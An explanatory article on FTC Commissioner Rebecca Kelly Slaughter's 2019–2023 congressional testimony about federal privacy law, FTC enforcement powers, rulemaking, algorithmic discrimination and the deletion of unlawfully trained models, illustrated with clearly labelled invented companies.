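# Rebecca Kelly Slaughter's testimony to Congress on privacy, algorithms and FTC powers, 2019 to 2023

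## Slaughter, the FTC and the hearings

Rebecca Kelly Slaughter is an American lawyer who sat on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, from May 2018 until President Trump dismissed her in March 2025. Between 2019 and 2023 she testified several times before the two congressional committees that oversee the agency, the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. The country had no general privacy law then, and the FTC policed the use of personal data mostly under a 1938 ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Slaughter asked Congress for a comprehensive privacy law, stronger enforcement powers, more staff and technologists (employees with technical rather than legal training), and limits on discriminatory uses of data.

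### Her career and the removal case

Slaughter came to the FTC from the Senate, where she had been chief counsel to Charles Schumer, the Democratic leader. She was sworn in on 2 May 2018, according to *Rebecca Slaughter*, a profile by the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI). The FTC has five commissioners who serve seven-year terms, and by law no more than three may belong to the same party. *Trump v. Slaughter* (Smith, 2026), a hostile commentary for the conservative Daily Signal, notes that Slaughter filled a Democratic seat. President Biden made her acting chair in January 2021, and she led the agency until Lina Khan took over that June. Biden later nominated her for another term, and the Senate confirmed her in 2024.

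Trump fired her together with Alvaro Bedoya, the only other Democrat still on the commission. The FTC Act allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump alleged none of these. He told the two that their continued service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision about an FTC commissioner whom President Roosevelt had fired. The Supreme Court suspended the district court's order and took the case before the appeals court decided it. On 29 June 2026 it ruled against her, six to three.

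In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power because it writes binding rules, investigates businesses, judges cases in-house and sues in federal court, and that the Constitution puts those who exercise such power under the president's control. Slaughter had argued that Congress relied on the 1935 decision when it built such agencies, and that it may set reasonable conditions on removal. Roberts answered that under her test Congress could take over the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department. Slaughter had spent years asking Congress to enlarge two of the powers that counted against her in court, rulemaking and penalties.

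The commissioners had described the FTC to Congress as an "independent agency", but the phrase now means much less than it did when Slaughter testified. Congress can still give the FTC new powers, but a president may remove the people who exercise them at any time over any disagreement. The ruling also threatens other multimember boards, because courts had at first applied *Humphrey's Executor* broadly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. The justices left the question of the Federal Reserve undecided.

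### What the FTC can do

The FTC, which Congress created in 1914, protects consumers and maintains competition. By November 2018 it had duties under more than 70 laws, according to the commissioners' joint statement in *Oversight of the Federal Trade Commission* (2024), the Senate Commerce Committee's record of a hearing that month. Only a few of those laws concern personal data, and each covers one sector, such as credit reports or banking. For personal data those laws don't cover, the agency relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act.

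Section 5 bans unfair or deceptive acts, along with unfair methods of competition. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, so a company that breaks its own privacy policy is easy to charge with deception. Unfairness is harder to prove, because the practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. By late 2018 the FTC had brought more than 60 privacy cases and more than 60 over poor data security, most of them for deception, unfairness or both.

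Cases usually end in a settlement in which the company accepts an order. The order forbids the conduct and often adds duties that the law itself does not impose. For example, after an intruder accessed more than 25 million names and email addresses of Uber's customers and drivers, the FTC's order required Uber to notify the agency of future incidents. A company that breaks an order can face a civil penalty, which is paid to the Treasury, but how well this threat deters companies depends on the agency's willingness to check compliance. The political firm Cambridge Analytica obtained data on nearly 87 million Facebook users while Facebook was under an FTC order dating from 2012. At the 2018 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal told the commissioners that proper enforcement of the order would have prevented this.

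Section 13(b) of the same act lets the FTC skip its in-house procedure and ask a federal judge to stop a practice. For decades, judges read the section as also letting them order companies to refund customers. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in April 2021, two days after Slaughter testified on the subject, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Testifies Before Congress on Its Work to Protect Consumers* (2021).

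The FTC can also write rules, and a company that knowingly breaks one can owe a civil penalty for a first offence. On most subjects the agency must use Section 18 rulemaking, also called Magnuson-Moss after the 1975 act that set it up. Its staff must publish an advance notice and send it to the oversight committees, show reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, publish a proposed text, offer a hearing at which opponents may cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts, and account for the rule's economic effects. Opponents can then challenge the evidence in court. The process takes years. At a May 2019 hearing, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the senior Republican on the House subcommittee, used the delay as an argument against the agency. She said it could already have finished if it had started eight or ten years earlier (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Oversight of the Federal Trade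 Commission*, 2021).

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments, responds to them and issues the final rule. The FTC may use this quicker process only where Congress has authorized it. By 2018, Congress had done so for children's privacy, financial data security and parts of credit reporting.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting information online from children under 13. It lets the FTC write the detailed rule by the APA route and seek civil penalties at once, powers the agency lacks under Section 5. The FTC obtained $650,000 from VTech, a maker of internet-connected toys, and $5.7 million from the video app Musical.ly, which became TikTok. Slaughter (2019), in *Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, cited COPPA as evidence that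 the agency uses such powers responsibly. She said it had amended the rule to deal with social networks, smartphones and location data, and had held workshops and taken public comment in the process. At the same hearing, however, Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, called COPPA's safe harbor provisions a "sham" and wanted the law substantially updated. Those provisions let companies follow an approved industry programme instead.

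### One company in 2019

Nightlog, an invented company, sells a sleep-tracking app for $40 a year. The company promises in its privacy policy never to share what the app records, but in 2019 it begins selling customers' bedtimes and heart rates to a data broker.

The broken promise makes this an easy case of deception. FTC lawyers can demand documents, bring a complaint under Section 5 and obtain an order that ends the sales. They cannot fine Nightlog, because Section 5 carries no civil penalty for a first offence. They can ask a judge for refunds under Section 13(b), but they would have to explain how much of the $40 a customer lost because Nightlog sold their heart rate data. Nightlog might also escape a Section 13(b) suit by stopping the sales as soon as it receives the FTC's first letter. Christine Wilson, a Republican commissioner, told the House subcommittee that a federal appeals court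 had ruled earlier in 2019 that the FTC could sue under Section 13(b) only over ongoing or imminent conduct. If Nightlog accepts an order and then breaks it, the FTC can seek a penalty.

Suppose instead that Nightlog never lied. Its policy discloses the sales in the nineteenth paragraph of a contract that customers must accept before the app will open. A deception case is still possible, since the FTC charged Sears in 2009 over tracking software that only a long licence agreement fully described, but it is much weaker. An unfairness case needs substantial injury, and Nightlog would reply that its customers agreed and that nobody lost money. The federal health privacy law doesn't help either because, as Wilson also pointed out, it applies to medical offices and not to wearables or apps. Lawyers call this model notice and consent, meaning that the company tells users what it does with their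 data and treats their agreement as permission. Slaughter repeatedly expresses dissatisfaction with it when she argues for a new law.

If Nightlog aimed the app at ten-year-olds without getting their parents' consent, the FTC could seek a civil penalty under COPPA straight away. If a charity ran the app, the FTC would have no case, because its Section 5 authority does not cover nonprofits. That authority also does not cover common carriers, such as telephone companies, when they act as carriers. If forty rival apps copied Nightlog's contract, the FTC could sue them one at a time or start a Section 18 rulemaking and wait for it to finish.

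### The hearings, 2019 to 2023

Slaughter's main appearances before the two committees fall into three roles: commissioner, acting chair and nominee.

| Date | Committee | Her role | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2019 | House Energy and Commerce, subcommittee | Commissioner | Privacy and data security |
| 5 August 2020 | Senate Commerce | Commissioner | General oversight of the FTC |
| 20 April 2021 | Senate Commerce | Acting chair | Refunds, pandemic fraud and the FTC's authority |
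| 27 April 2021 | House Energy and Commerce, subcommittee | Acting chair | Bill to restore refunds under Section 13(b) |
| 28 July 2021 | House Energy and Commerce, subcommittee | Commissioner | 16 bills on the FTC and consumer protection |
| 18 April 2023 | House Energy and Commerce, subcommittee | Commissioner | The FTC's budget |
| September 2023 | Senate Commerce | Nominee | Nomination hearing for another term |

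Slaughter had the most room to shape the FTC's testimony in April 2021. On April 20 she led the agency's delegation at a hearing on its "endangered consumer redress authority", as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Strengthening the Federal Trade Commission's Authority to Protect Consumers* (2021) calls it. A week later, after the agency had lost that authority, she was the only witness on the first panel of the House hearing, according to a summary by the ESP Coalition, an email industry group. By July she was again one of five commissioners, and the new chair, Lina Khan, spoke first for the agency, giving initial views on some of the 16 bills (*Oral Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan*, 2021).

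Democrats ran the House committee in 2019 and 2021, and its leaders largely agreed with what Slaughter wanted. By April 2023 Republicans held the House and McMorris Rodgers chaired the full committee. In 2019 she had told the commissioners that she was sceptical of delegating broad authority to the FTC or any other agency. At the nomination hearing, senators were judging whether Slaughter should keep her seat, so she had good reason to be careful.

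### Whose view a hearing record holds

The longest text in a hearing record is usually the commission's joint statement, which describes the agency's work and its requests to Congress. According to a footnote in the 2018 statement, of a kind that FTC testimony customarily includes, the written statement gives the views of the commission, while oral statements and answers to questions give those of individual commissioners. A joint statement is therefore evidence of what Slaughter was willing to endorse alongside Republican colleagues, though she may have preferred different wording or wanted more.

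In her own opening statement in May 2019, Slaughter took some care over which views she presented as personal. She spoke "on behalf of the FTC" and introduced her request for a privacy law as an echo of the chairman, Joseph Simons, and most of the other commissioners. Later in the same five minutes she criticized notice and consent, and in the transcript she calls this criticism one of her "own observations". The word "own" is missing from her prepared text. That text also includes estimates of how many people the FTC could hire with more money, which she skipped when she spoke.

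Slaughter (2020), in *Opening Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, said she would confine her oral remarks to the pandemic and its burden on children, workers and patients. Leaving privacy out of those remarks is little evidence that she had lost interest in it that summer. Her statements as acting chair call for a different caution, because someone in that post has an institution to defend. Slaughter (2021), in *Opening Statement of Acting Chairwoman Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, thanked the senators on behalf of the agency's staff as well as herself.

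Spoken answers are the least guarded of the four kinds of text and count as personal views, even when a witness says "we". Simons corrected himself in May 2019 while explaining why Congress should make the hard choices about privacy: "So our view is that--my view is that you should make those judgments." How to read Slaughter's "we" likewise depends on whether she is reporting what the agency has done or arguing for what it should do.

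After a hearing, members send further questions (in May 2019 they had ten business days to do so), and each witness replies in writing, under her or his own name, weeks or months later. Slaughter's written answers are also her personal views, and they tend to be more exact than anything said aloud because she had time to draft them. After the 2018 hearing, five senators sent questions to all five commissioners, and the committee printed the replies in the same appendix, so readers can compare Slaughter's with those of her Republican colleagues.

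## A comprehensive federal privacy law

In May 2019 Slaughter asked Congress for a comprehensive privacy law that would let the FTC seek civil penalties, make targeted rules under the Administrative Procedure Act, and exercise jurisdiction over nonprofits and common carriers. Simons and Wilson, both Republicans, asked the House Energy and Commerce Committee for the same powers that morning. The commissioners disagreed, however, about how far a federal law should override state laws, and later about what the FTC should do while Congress had not passed one.

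"Targeted" authority meant that Congress would settle the main questions and let the FTC update the answers. Simons told the Senate Commerce Committee in August 2020, for example, that COPPA's original language did not include photos because few people uploaded them when Congress wrote it, and that targeted authority lets the FTC change such a definition. At the same hearing, Senator Gary Peters described a breach at a Michigan health care provider that may have exposed the records of about 6,000 patients. Wilson then pointed out that jurisdiction over nonprofits matters because many American health care providers are nonprofits.

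These powers would help the FTC enforce a law, but they do not specify what companies may do with data. In 2019 Slaughter criticized the existing approach to data use and only outlined a replacement.

### Why she thought notice and consent had failed

Slaughter granted that notice and consent began as a sensible idea, but it works only if people can understand the notice and are free to refuse. She argued that neither condition holds any longer.

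Most privacy notices are long contracts that users click through, and few people have the time or legal training to understand them. Rohit Chopra, the other Democratic commissioner, told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that by some estimates an American would need about 250 hours a year to read them all. Some companies publish no notice. Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, cited a report that 85 percent of the apps and browser extensions in Google's Chrome Web Store had no privacy policy. No national law required one, and the FTC has little to charge as deception when a company makes no promises.

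Slaughter's second point is that many people have to hand over control of their data, because they need the services every day and have no more private competitor to turn to. Chopra gave the examples of filling out a job application and enrolling in school. Kelly suggested standard labels, with a dollar sign to show that a company sells data, and Wilson thought that consumers can decide in their own interest if they have information about their choices. Better notices would not give a job applicant a choice, however, because an applicant who understands the contract still has to sign it.

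Slaughter's claim about choice is too broad if it covers every service. Someone who dislikes a flashlight app's terms can download another, but they would have to read a stack of privacy policies to choose one, so notices remain a problem even where competition is healthy. With a school's learning platform, the main problem is that families can't refuse. Either problem alone makes a user's agreement poor evidence that they accept what the company does.

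Simons warned that if a strict privacy law requires users to opt in, large platforms that deal with consumers directly will get permission easily, while new and small companies will struggle. His warning is also another reason to rely less on consent. Republicans worried that any detailed law would put small companies at this disadvantage. McMorris Rodgers said that investment in European startups was down 40 percent and blamed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Wilson shared the worry but called the research preliminary. Chopra thought that the GDPR was hard on small firms partly because it relies on broad principles, and that clear prohibitions would be easier to follow.

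Slaughter said very little in 2019 about what should replace consent. Kathy Castor asked whether a new law should include the "reasonable collection limitation" from a 2012 FTC report, under which a company collects only data that fit the context of a transaction or its relationship with the customer. Slaughter spent most of her time on Castor's earlier question about fines. As the chair moved to cut her off, she gave what she called the short version of her answer on "purpose limitations": "I agree. I think they are really important." She did not say how strict the limits should be or whether a customer could waive them.

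### When a federal law should override state laws

Greg Walden, the senior Republican on the full committee, asked all five commissioners about preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal law. California had passed its own privacy act, and other states were considering similar laws. Simons, Wilson and Phillips favoured preemption, though Simons said the federal law would first have to be "substantial enough". He and Wilson would also have let state attorneys general enforce the federal law.

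Wilson told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that one state's bill might require companies to ask permission before using data while another's might let them use it until the customer objects, and that businesses cannot comply with both. But a company that asks everybody for permission would usually satisfy both states, at some cost. Phillips made a stronger argument using the federal health privacy law, which sets a minimum and lets states go further. He said that studies show the extra state laws slowed the adoption of electronic medical records. He added that large firms can more easily afford to comply with several laws than small ones can.

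Slaughter was sympathetic to uniformity but would not support a federal law that lowered existing state standards. She wanted a federal law to protect people at least as well as states can and to leave states room to fill any gaps. Chopra also urged caution. He pointed to an Illinois law on biometric data and recalled that federal preemption of state mortgage laws had stopped states from protecting homeowners before the financial crisis.

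Suppose a state requires shops to get written permission before scanning customers' faces. A federal law that cancels this rule and requires only a sign fails Slaughter's test. A federal law that likewise requires written permission passes the first part of the test, but it fails the second part if it prevents the state from responding when shops start identifying customers by the way they walk. If states can respond, businesses no longer have the single national rule that Walden wanted. Slaughter's test thus allows much less uniformity than her sympathetic opening suggested.

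She was more direct in August 2020, when Senator Jerry Moran asked about a uniform national standard. She told the Senate Commerce Committee that she supported a national floor, meaning a minimum that states may exceed, but would be concerned if the floor were too low, if the law invalidated stronger state statutes, or if it stopped states from innovating. Phillips replied that a single standard is also easier for consumers to understand. That is a fair point against a patchwork of notices, but it matters less if people don't read them.

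### Online schooling and a second route

Slaughter used the hurried move to online schooling during the pandemic as an example of consent failing. At best, she said, children in many families would spend hours that year, with little supervision, on shared devices hastily filled with new apps. Schools that reopened would collect still more data to trace infections and manage quarantines. Wealthy families could pay for services that protected privacy, she wrote, while poor children "may pay by sacrificing their privacy".

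Existing law did little to protect these children. Slaughter told the Senate Commerce Committee that COPPA requires little beyond a parent's permission and reasonable data security. Permission means little when the parent's alternative is to keep the child out of class, and the law does not require it for teenagers. Slaughter was responding to Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who had cited a report that girls aged 10 to 14 were spending three to four hours a day on TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram. Simons, who answered Capito first, agreed that the problem went beyond broken promises, saying that what a company does with data "may not be proper even if you don't say anything about it".

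In 2019, Slaughter mostly asked Congress to give the FTC more powers. By August 2020, she was also asking for "meaningful limitations on the collection and use of data" and for bans on discriminatory practices, dark patterns and data abuses. Dark patterns are designs that trick or steer people into choices they didn't mean to make, such as an account that is much harder to close than to open.

Slaughter also wrote that, until Congress acted, the commission should consider a Section 18 rulemaking on serious data abuses. Later in the hearing, Peters asked about data brokers that buy location data from phones and had reportedly tracked people at protests and places of worship. Slaughter answered that privacy notices are buried in policies that people must accept in full, and that almost none of this controls what happens when a company passes the data on. She wanted the FTC to start the slow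 process of writing a rule and "not just wait for Congress to act".

She told Peters that the FTC's authority, which in privacy cases rests mostly on deception, "really doesn't reach that kind of behavior". This is hard to reconcile with her proposal for a Section 18 rule, which can only address practices that are unfair or deceptive under the same act. If the act doesn't cover the sale of location data, a rule can't either. Her proposal makes sense only if the FTC had been underusing the ban on unfair practices. Her criticism of notice and consent would help the FTC prove part of an unfairness claim, because people can hardly avoid an injury that follows from a contract they can't understand or can't refuse. The FTC would still have to show that the injury was substantial.

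### From privacy to data abuses

Slaughter did not ask for a privacy law in her opening statement of 20 April 2021, when she was acting chair. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Hearing on Strengthening the Federal Trade Commission's Authority to Protect Consumers* (2021) records that she asked for a repair to Section 13(b), more money, broader civil penalties, a fund for consumer refunds, and the right to bring penalty cases without the Justice Department. The senior Republican, Roger Wicker, opened by calling for uniform privacy legislation. Slaughter probably left the subject out because the hearing was about Section 13(b), on which the Supreme Court was about to rule.

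She returned to the subject before the House subcommittee that July, when she preferred the term "data abuses" to "privacy" and proposed data minimization. She had used the term with the senators a year earlier as one item in a list of practices that a privacy law should ban, but now she used it for the whole problem. A company can use data to discriminate or to keep competitors out of a market without revealing anybody's secrets, whereas "privacy" suggests that the harm lies in other people learning something about you.

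Data minimization means that a company may collect only the data it needs for the service a customer has requested, and may use the data only for that service. In one version of the Nightlog example, the invented sleep app's contract discloses in its nineteenth paragraph that the company sells heart rates to a broker. The customer's agreement gives Nightlog a strong defence under notice and consent, but it makes no difference under data minimization, because Nightlog doesn't need to sell heart rates to produce a sleep report.

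Nightlog could still record bedtimes and heart rates, which the report needs, and take a card number to collect its $40. It could not copy customers' contact lists or log where they go during the day, even if it never shared the information. If it added a snoring detector, it could turn on the microphone only for customers who asked for that feature.

Some uses are harder to classify. Nightlog might want to use last year's recordings to improve its software. Customers would eventually get better reports, but tonight's report doesn't depend on it. A strict rule would forbid this use, while an exception for "product improvement" could allow nearly anything. Nightlog might also start calling itself a "sleep and special offers" service, so that customers have supposedly requested the advertising too. The law therefore has to say who defines the service. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who chaired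 the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 2019, had suggested to the committee a standard based on what consumers would reasonably expect, which for someone who downloads a sleep tracker is a sleep report.

Free apps raise a more serious objection to data minimization. Pallone complained of flashlight apps that collect a user's precise location and sell it, but those sales may fund the apps. Walden had called the use of personal data an exchange for services, one that people don't always notice but do benefit from. Data minimization would rule out this source of revenue, so developers would have to charge users, show advertisements that don't depend on personal data, or stop offering the app. Whether users would be worse off depends on whether they had knowingly agreed to the exchange, and Slaughter argued against notice and consent on the grounds that most had not.

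### Who should write the rules

Walden reminded the commissioners in 2019 that the FTC had once received broad rulemaking power and gone further than Congress and the public would support. He asked whether Simons was concerned about receiving such power again. "I have substantial concerns and please do not do it", Simons told the House Energy and Commerce Committee. He feared that the agency would become politicized, and he wanted elected officials to make the value judgments that privacy involves.

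The fullest version of the argument came in another answer at that hearing. The speaker described two people who walk past a Starbucks and each receive an advertisement on their phone. One is pleased to save a dollar on a latte, and the other finds it creepy that the company knew where they were. The speaker considered both reactions reasonable and said the choice between them should be made through the democratic process, not by "five of us or maybe even just three of us". The speaker added that rules ought to last, and that a new majority might change them. The transcript attributes this answer to Simons, but it is probably Phillips's, because it responds to a follow-up to a question for Phillips and begins by thanking the questioner "again".

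Slaughter agreed with Simons on the power Congress should grant, because she too had asked only for targeted authority. The dispute began when she wanted to use Section 18, which the FTC already had. Wilson (2020), in *Oral Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson, FTC*, asked for "narrow and targeted" rulemaking as part of a new law and did not mention Section 18. She later became open to a Section 18 rule on privacy as Congress continued to stall, but withdrew her support after the Democratic majority changed the FTC's procedures in July 2021. The changes let the chair choose the official who presides over a rulemaking hearing and dropped a required staff report. The majority regarded the old steps as delays the statute did not require, while Wilson thought they had protected the public's chance to be heard.

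Slaughter replied to the critics that a Section 18 rule can reach only conduct that is already illegal. This is right in a narrow sense. To ban location advertising, for example, the FTC must show that the practice is unfair or deceptive, with evidence that will survive a challenge in court.

But the reply understates the effect of a rule. "Unfair" is an open standard, and until the FTC or a court applies it to a practice, companies may reasonably disagree about whether the practice is illegal. A rule settles that question for a whole industry and exposes first offenders to civil penalties. Without a rule, the FTC has to prove unfairness against each of the forty apps that copied Nightlog's contract, whereas under a rule it can obtain a penalty by proving that a company sold the data and knew, or should have known, that the rule forbade the sale.

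Phillips told the Senate Commerce Committee in April 2021 that it makes sense to post a speed limit and fine drivers who exceed it, but not to tell people to drive at a "fair speed" and then fine them for going over 65. He was arguing against penalties for breaking vague standards. His comparison also supports rules, since a rule states the limit in advance, and Phillips himself listed rules among the cases where penalties are appropriate. The remaining objection is that Congress should set the limit.

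That objection has some force for privacy, where people want different things. The worry about shifting majorities has also grown since the Supreme Court's 2026 decision, because a president can now replace commissioners at will. Section 18 offers some protection, because the FTC must follow the same slow procedure to repeal a rule as to make one. But Congress had been discussing privacy legislation for years without passing any, and Slaughter was proposing a rule for the meantime.

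### The 2022 bill and the unfinished rule

In July 2022 the House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill required data minimization, included civil rights provisions, and would have overridden most state privacy laws, with a few exceptions including the Illinois biometric law that Chopra had mentioned. In August the FTC voted three to two to publish an advance notice on "commercial surveillance" and data security, the first formal step towards a Section 18 rule. Phillips dissented because he thought Congress should decide the questions, and Wilson because she feared the notice would give opponents of the bill an excuse to abandon it.

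In *Commissioner Slaughter Opening Statement*, Slaughter (2023) told the House subcommittee the following April that a comprehensive law was still "the best possible path for protecting Americans from data abuses". She said a rule might achieve more than suing companies one at a time, but far less than new legislation could. A rule would do less than a law because of the limits of Section 18. Congress can forbid an app to collect contact lists it doesn't need without having to prove substantial injury, as the FTC must. She recommended that members and their staff use the public comments on the notice as a resource for writing the law.

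By then the 2022 bill had died without a full House vote. Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California had objected that it did not guarantee the same essential protections as her state's law. Her objection was close to the test Slaughter had given Walden in 2019. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, thought the bill's enforcement provisions were too weak. The FTC's rulemaking had not produced a proposed rule when Trump fired Slaughter in March 2025, two and a half years after the advance notice.

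Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers tried again in April 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. Their draft combined data minimization with preemption and would have ended the FTC's rulemaking on the ground that Congress had dealt with the subject. House leaders objected, and in June the committee cancelled its vote on the bill minutes before the session was due to start. McMorris Rodgers left Congress at the end of the year. Brett Guthrie, who had asked the commissioners in 2019 how a privacy law could avoid crushing small companies, succeeded her as chair. In February 2025 he set up a working group of Republicans to start on another bill.

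## Algorithmic discrimination and the need for technologists

The 2022 privacy bill would have barred companies from using personal data in ways that discriminate by race, sex or disability. Slaughter had been speaking about this problem since at least January 2020. Her main concern was algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system treats a protected group worse, whether or not anyone intended it. She gave the subject only a few sentences in the House hearings of May 2019 and July 2021, and her fullest account of it is a law journal article.

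### What she told Congress

Robin Kelly raised the issue of biased algorithms in May 2019. She cited reports that employers had advertised jobs on Facebook only to men and had built software that ranked women lower. She asked Chopra, not Slaughter, whether Congress should ban discriminatory uses of personal data. Chopra told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that it should, because machine learning lets firms evade discrimination laws, sometimes without knowing it.

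Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat who co-chaired the House's AI caucus, put a similar question to Simons. Simons described a case against a background-screening company whose algorithm had attached criminal records to the wrong people. That case was about accuracy, but a screening company can match every record to the right person and still disadvantage Black applicants if the police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct. When McNerney asked whether the FTC was considering any other harms from AI, Simons could not think of one, so McNerney invited the other commissioners to answer. Chopra mentioned algorithms that help sellers collude on prices, and Slaughter did not speak.

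In her opening statement to the Senate in August 2020, Slaughter wrote that "privacy and data issues are also equity and civil rights issues". She was writing about schoolchildren, up to one in six of whom lacked the equipment for online lessons. She asked for a ban on discriminatory practices, which could have covered a biased algorithm, but her statement did not mention algorithms.

In July 2021, Slaughter listed "algorithmic bias" among the topics of an FTC conference held the day before, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Transforming the FTC* (2023). She also suggested pairing data minimization with limits on use, so that companies could not use the data they collect to build tools that "imperil people's civil rights". Data minimization alone would not stop discrimination, because a lender, for example, needs to know an applicant's income and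 debts and can use that same data to discriminate.

Slaughter had to leave that hearing just as McNerney's turn came, and she offered to answer further questions in writing. Khan told McNerney that civil rights groups feared AI could make discrimination worse. Chopra asked who is accountable when an AI system breaks the law, and how anyone would audit it.

### What she said outside Congress

*Algorithms and Economic Justice* (Slaughter, 2020), a speech at UCLA's law school, began with the known dangers of algorithms in policing and sentencing, then turned to the economy. According to CDIA, a trade association for consumer data companies, Slaughter said the FTC could use "its unfairness authority to target algorithmic injustice". In February 2021, as acting chair, she told the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, that she had asked FTC staff to investigate biased algorithms.

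*Algorithms and Economic Justice*, an article Slaughter published with Kopec and Batal later that year, grew out of the speech. It describes harms in employment, credit, health care and housing. Some of these harms come from bad design. A company may train a system on skewed data, draw conclusions the data cannot support, or fail to test the results. Amazon, for example, trained a hiring tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and the tool learned to mark women down.

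Testing might have caught a subtler mistake in health care. Hospitals chose patients for extra help using software that predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues calculated in *Science* in 2019 that fixing this would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

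Well-designed systems can also discriminate, by using a neutral fact as a proxy for a protected trait. The Regulatory Review's *Algorithmic Decisions and Their Human Consequences* (2021), a summary of the article, reports Slaughter's view that algorithms hide and amplify bias because companies run them as "black boxes". When a model rejects a loan applicant, the applicant sees only the rejection and has no open mistreatment to complain about, such as an insult from a loan officer.

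### A lender that never asks about race

Quickbridge, a fictional online lender, uses a model to approve or refuse loans of $5,000. The model's inputs include an applicant's ZIP code but not their race. Because many American cities are segregated, a ZIP code often predicts race quite well. Among applicants with the same income, debts and repayment history, Quickbridge refuses 30 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of white ones.

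The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the obvious law to use. It forbids creditors to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other traits, and the FTC enforces it against nonbank lenders. Quickbridge has plainly broken the law if its analysts chose ZIP codes to keep out Black applicants. If they chose them only because ZIP codes help predict default, the FTC has to argue disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice can be illegal because of its effects. The FTC would show the gap between 30 and 15 percent, and Quickbridge would reply that it has a business need to predict default. The FTC would then look for a model that predicts default about as well with a smaller gap.

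The gap is difficult to find. Outside mortgages, the rules under ECOA generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about race, so Quickbridge has no record of the two percentages. Lenders may collect the information to test themselves, though few do. Slaughter and colleagues treated such testing as a sign of good faith, and a failure to test as indifference to disparities in credit. That is a sensible use of an enforcer's discretion, but it doesn't require Quickbridge to test. ECOA also covers only credit. If Quickbridge sells its scores to employers, other civil rights laws apply, and other agencies enforce them.

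Section 5's ban on unfair practices has no such boundary. Going without the loan or paying more elsewhere injures a refused applicant. Applicants can't reasonably avoid this injury, because they don't know that their ZIP code counted against them and can't be expected to move house to get a $5,000 loan. Quickbridge's best defence is that better predictions make loans cheaper for everyone else, and the FTC would have to show that the harm outweighs this benefit. Even if the FTC won, it could not obtain a civil penalty for a first offence.

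COPPA can help against algorithmic discrimination only incidentally, because it governs how companies collect children's data. If Quickbridge had trained its model on records of in-game purchases by children under 13, collected without their parents' consent, the FTC could seek a penalty for the way the company obtained the data without having to prove discrimination. It could not use COPPA against a discriminatory model built from adults' data.

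Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to report on their business, even when it does not suspect wrongdoing. In December 2020 the FTC sent such orders to nine social media and video companies and asked, among other things, how they apply algorithms to personal information. An order to Quickbridge and its rivals could reveal which of them use ZIP codes and whether they test for bias. It would not make them change their models, and the process is slow. The FTC published its staff report on the nine companies in September 2024, almost four years after sending the orders.

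None of these laws requires Quickbridge to test its model before using it, or to show the results to anyone. The FTC has to suspect a problem first, and an opaque model gives it little reason to. This is the best argument for the legislation that Slaughter wanted, which would have made companies more open about their systems and accountable for the results. A duty to test would make the company do this work, since it has the model and the data.

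### Deleting the algorithm

Slaughter was also enthusiastic about algorithmic disgorgement, which means ordering a company to delete models or algorithms built with unlawfully obtained data. The best-known early example is the FTC's 2021 order against Everalbum, a California company with a photo storage app, Ever.

In 2017 Everalbum added a feature that used facial recognition to group photos of the same person. It later told users that it would not apply facial recognition unless they turned it on. But for most users, the feature was on by default until April 2019, and they could not turn it off. Everalbum also used faces from users' photos to develop technology that it sold to businesses. It promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but it kept them.

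The FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum in January 2021 and made it final in May, while Slaughter was acting chair. Everalbum paid no penalty but had to delete the photos from closed accounts, the facial data of users who had not agreed to its collection, and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The company said it had already released a newer model developed without users' photos, so the order may have been less of a burden than it seems.

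Chopra explained the purpose of the remedy to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in July 2021. YouTube had agreed in 2019 to pay $170 million for collecting children's data without their parents' consent, and Chopra complained that the settlement had let it "keep the algorithms that were illegally enhanced by their spying on children". A company that earns more from a model than it pays in penalties profits from breaking the law, unless it has to delete the model. Slaughter had also voted against the settlement, but mainly because it relied on channel owners to say honestly which videos were for children.

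In her article and in the February 2021 speech, Slaughter argued that companies should not profit from unlawfully collected data or from algorithms developed with it. She did not raise the remedy, deletion, in her spoken testimony that July, most likely because she was asking Congress for powers the FTC lacked, and the FTC was already ordering deletion. But the Supreme Court had just ended the FTC's decades-long use of Section 13(b) to obtain refunds, a remedy that, like deletion, the statute did not clearly authorize. She would have had good reason to ask Congress to write deletion into law.

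The FTC required companies to destroy algorithms several more times. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy algorithms built with data from a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. In 2023 the FTC obtained similar terms from Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, and Edmodo, an online learning platform. To try to prevent the misuse of children's data, the commission also adopted changes to the COPPA rule in January 2025 that require a company to get separate parental consent before it gives a child's data to another firm to train AI. Most companies had to comply by April 2026.

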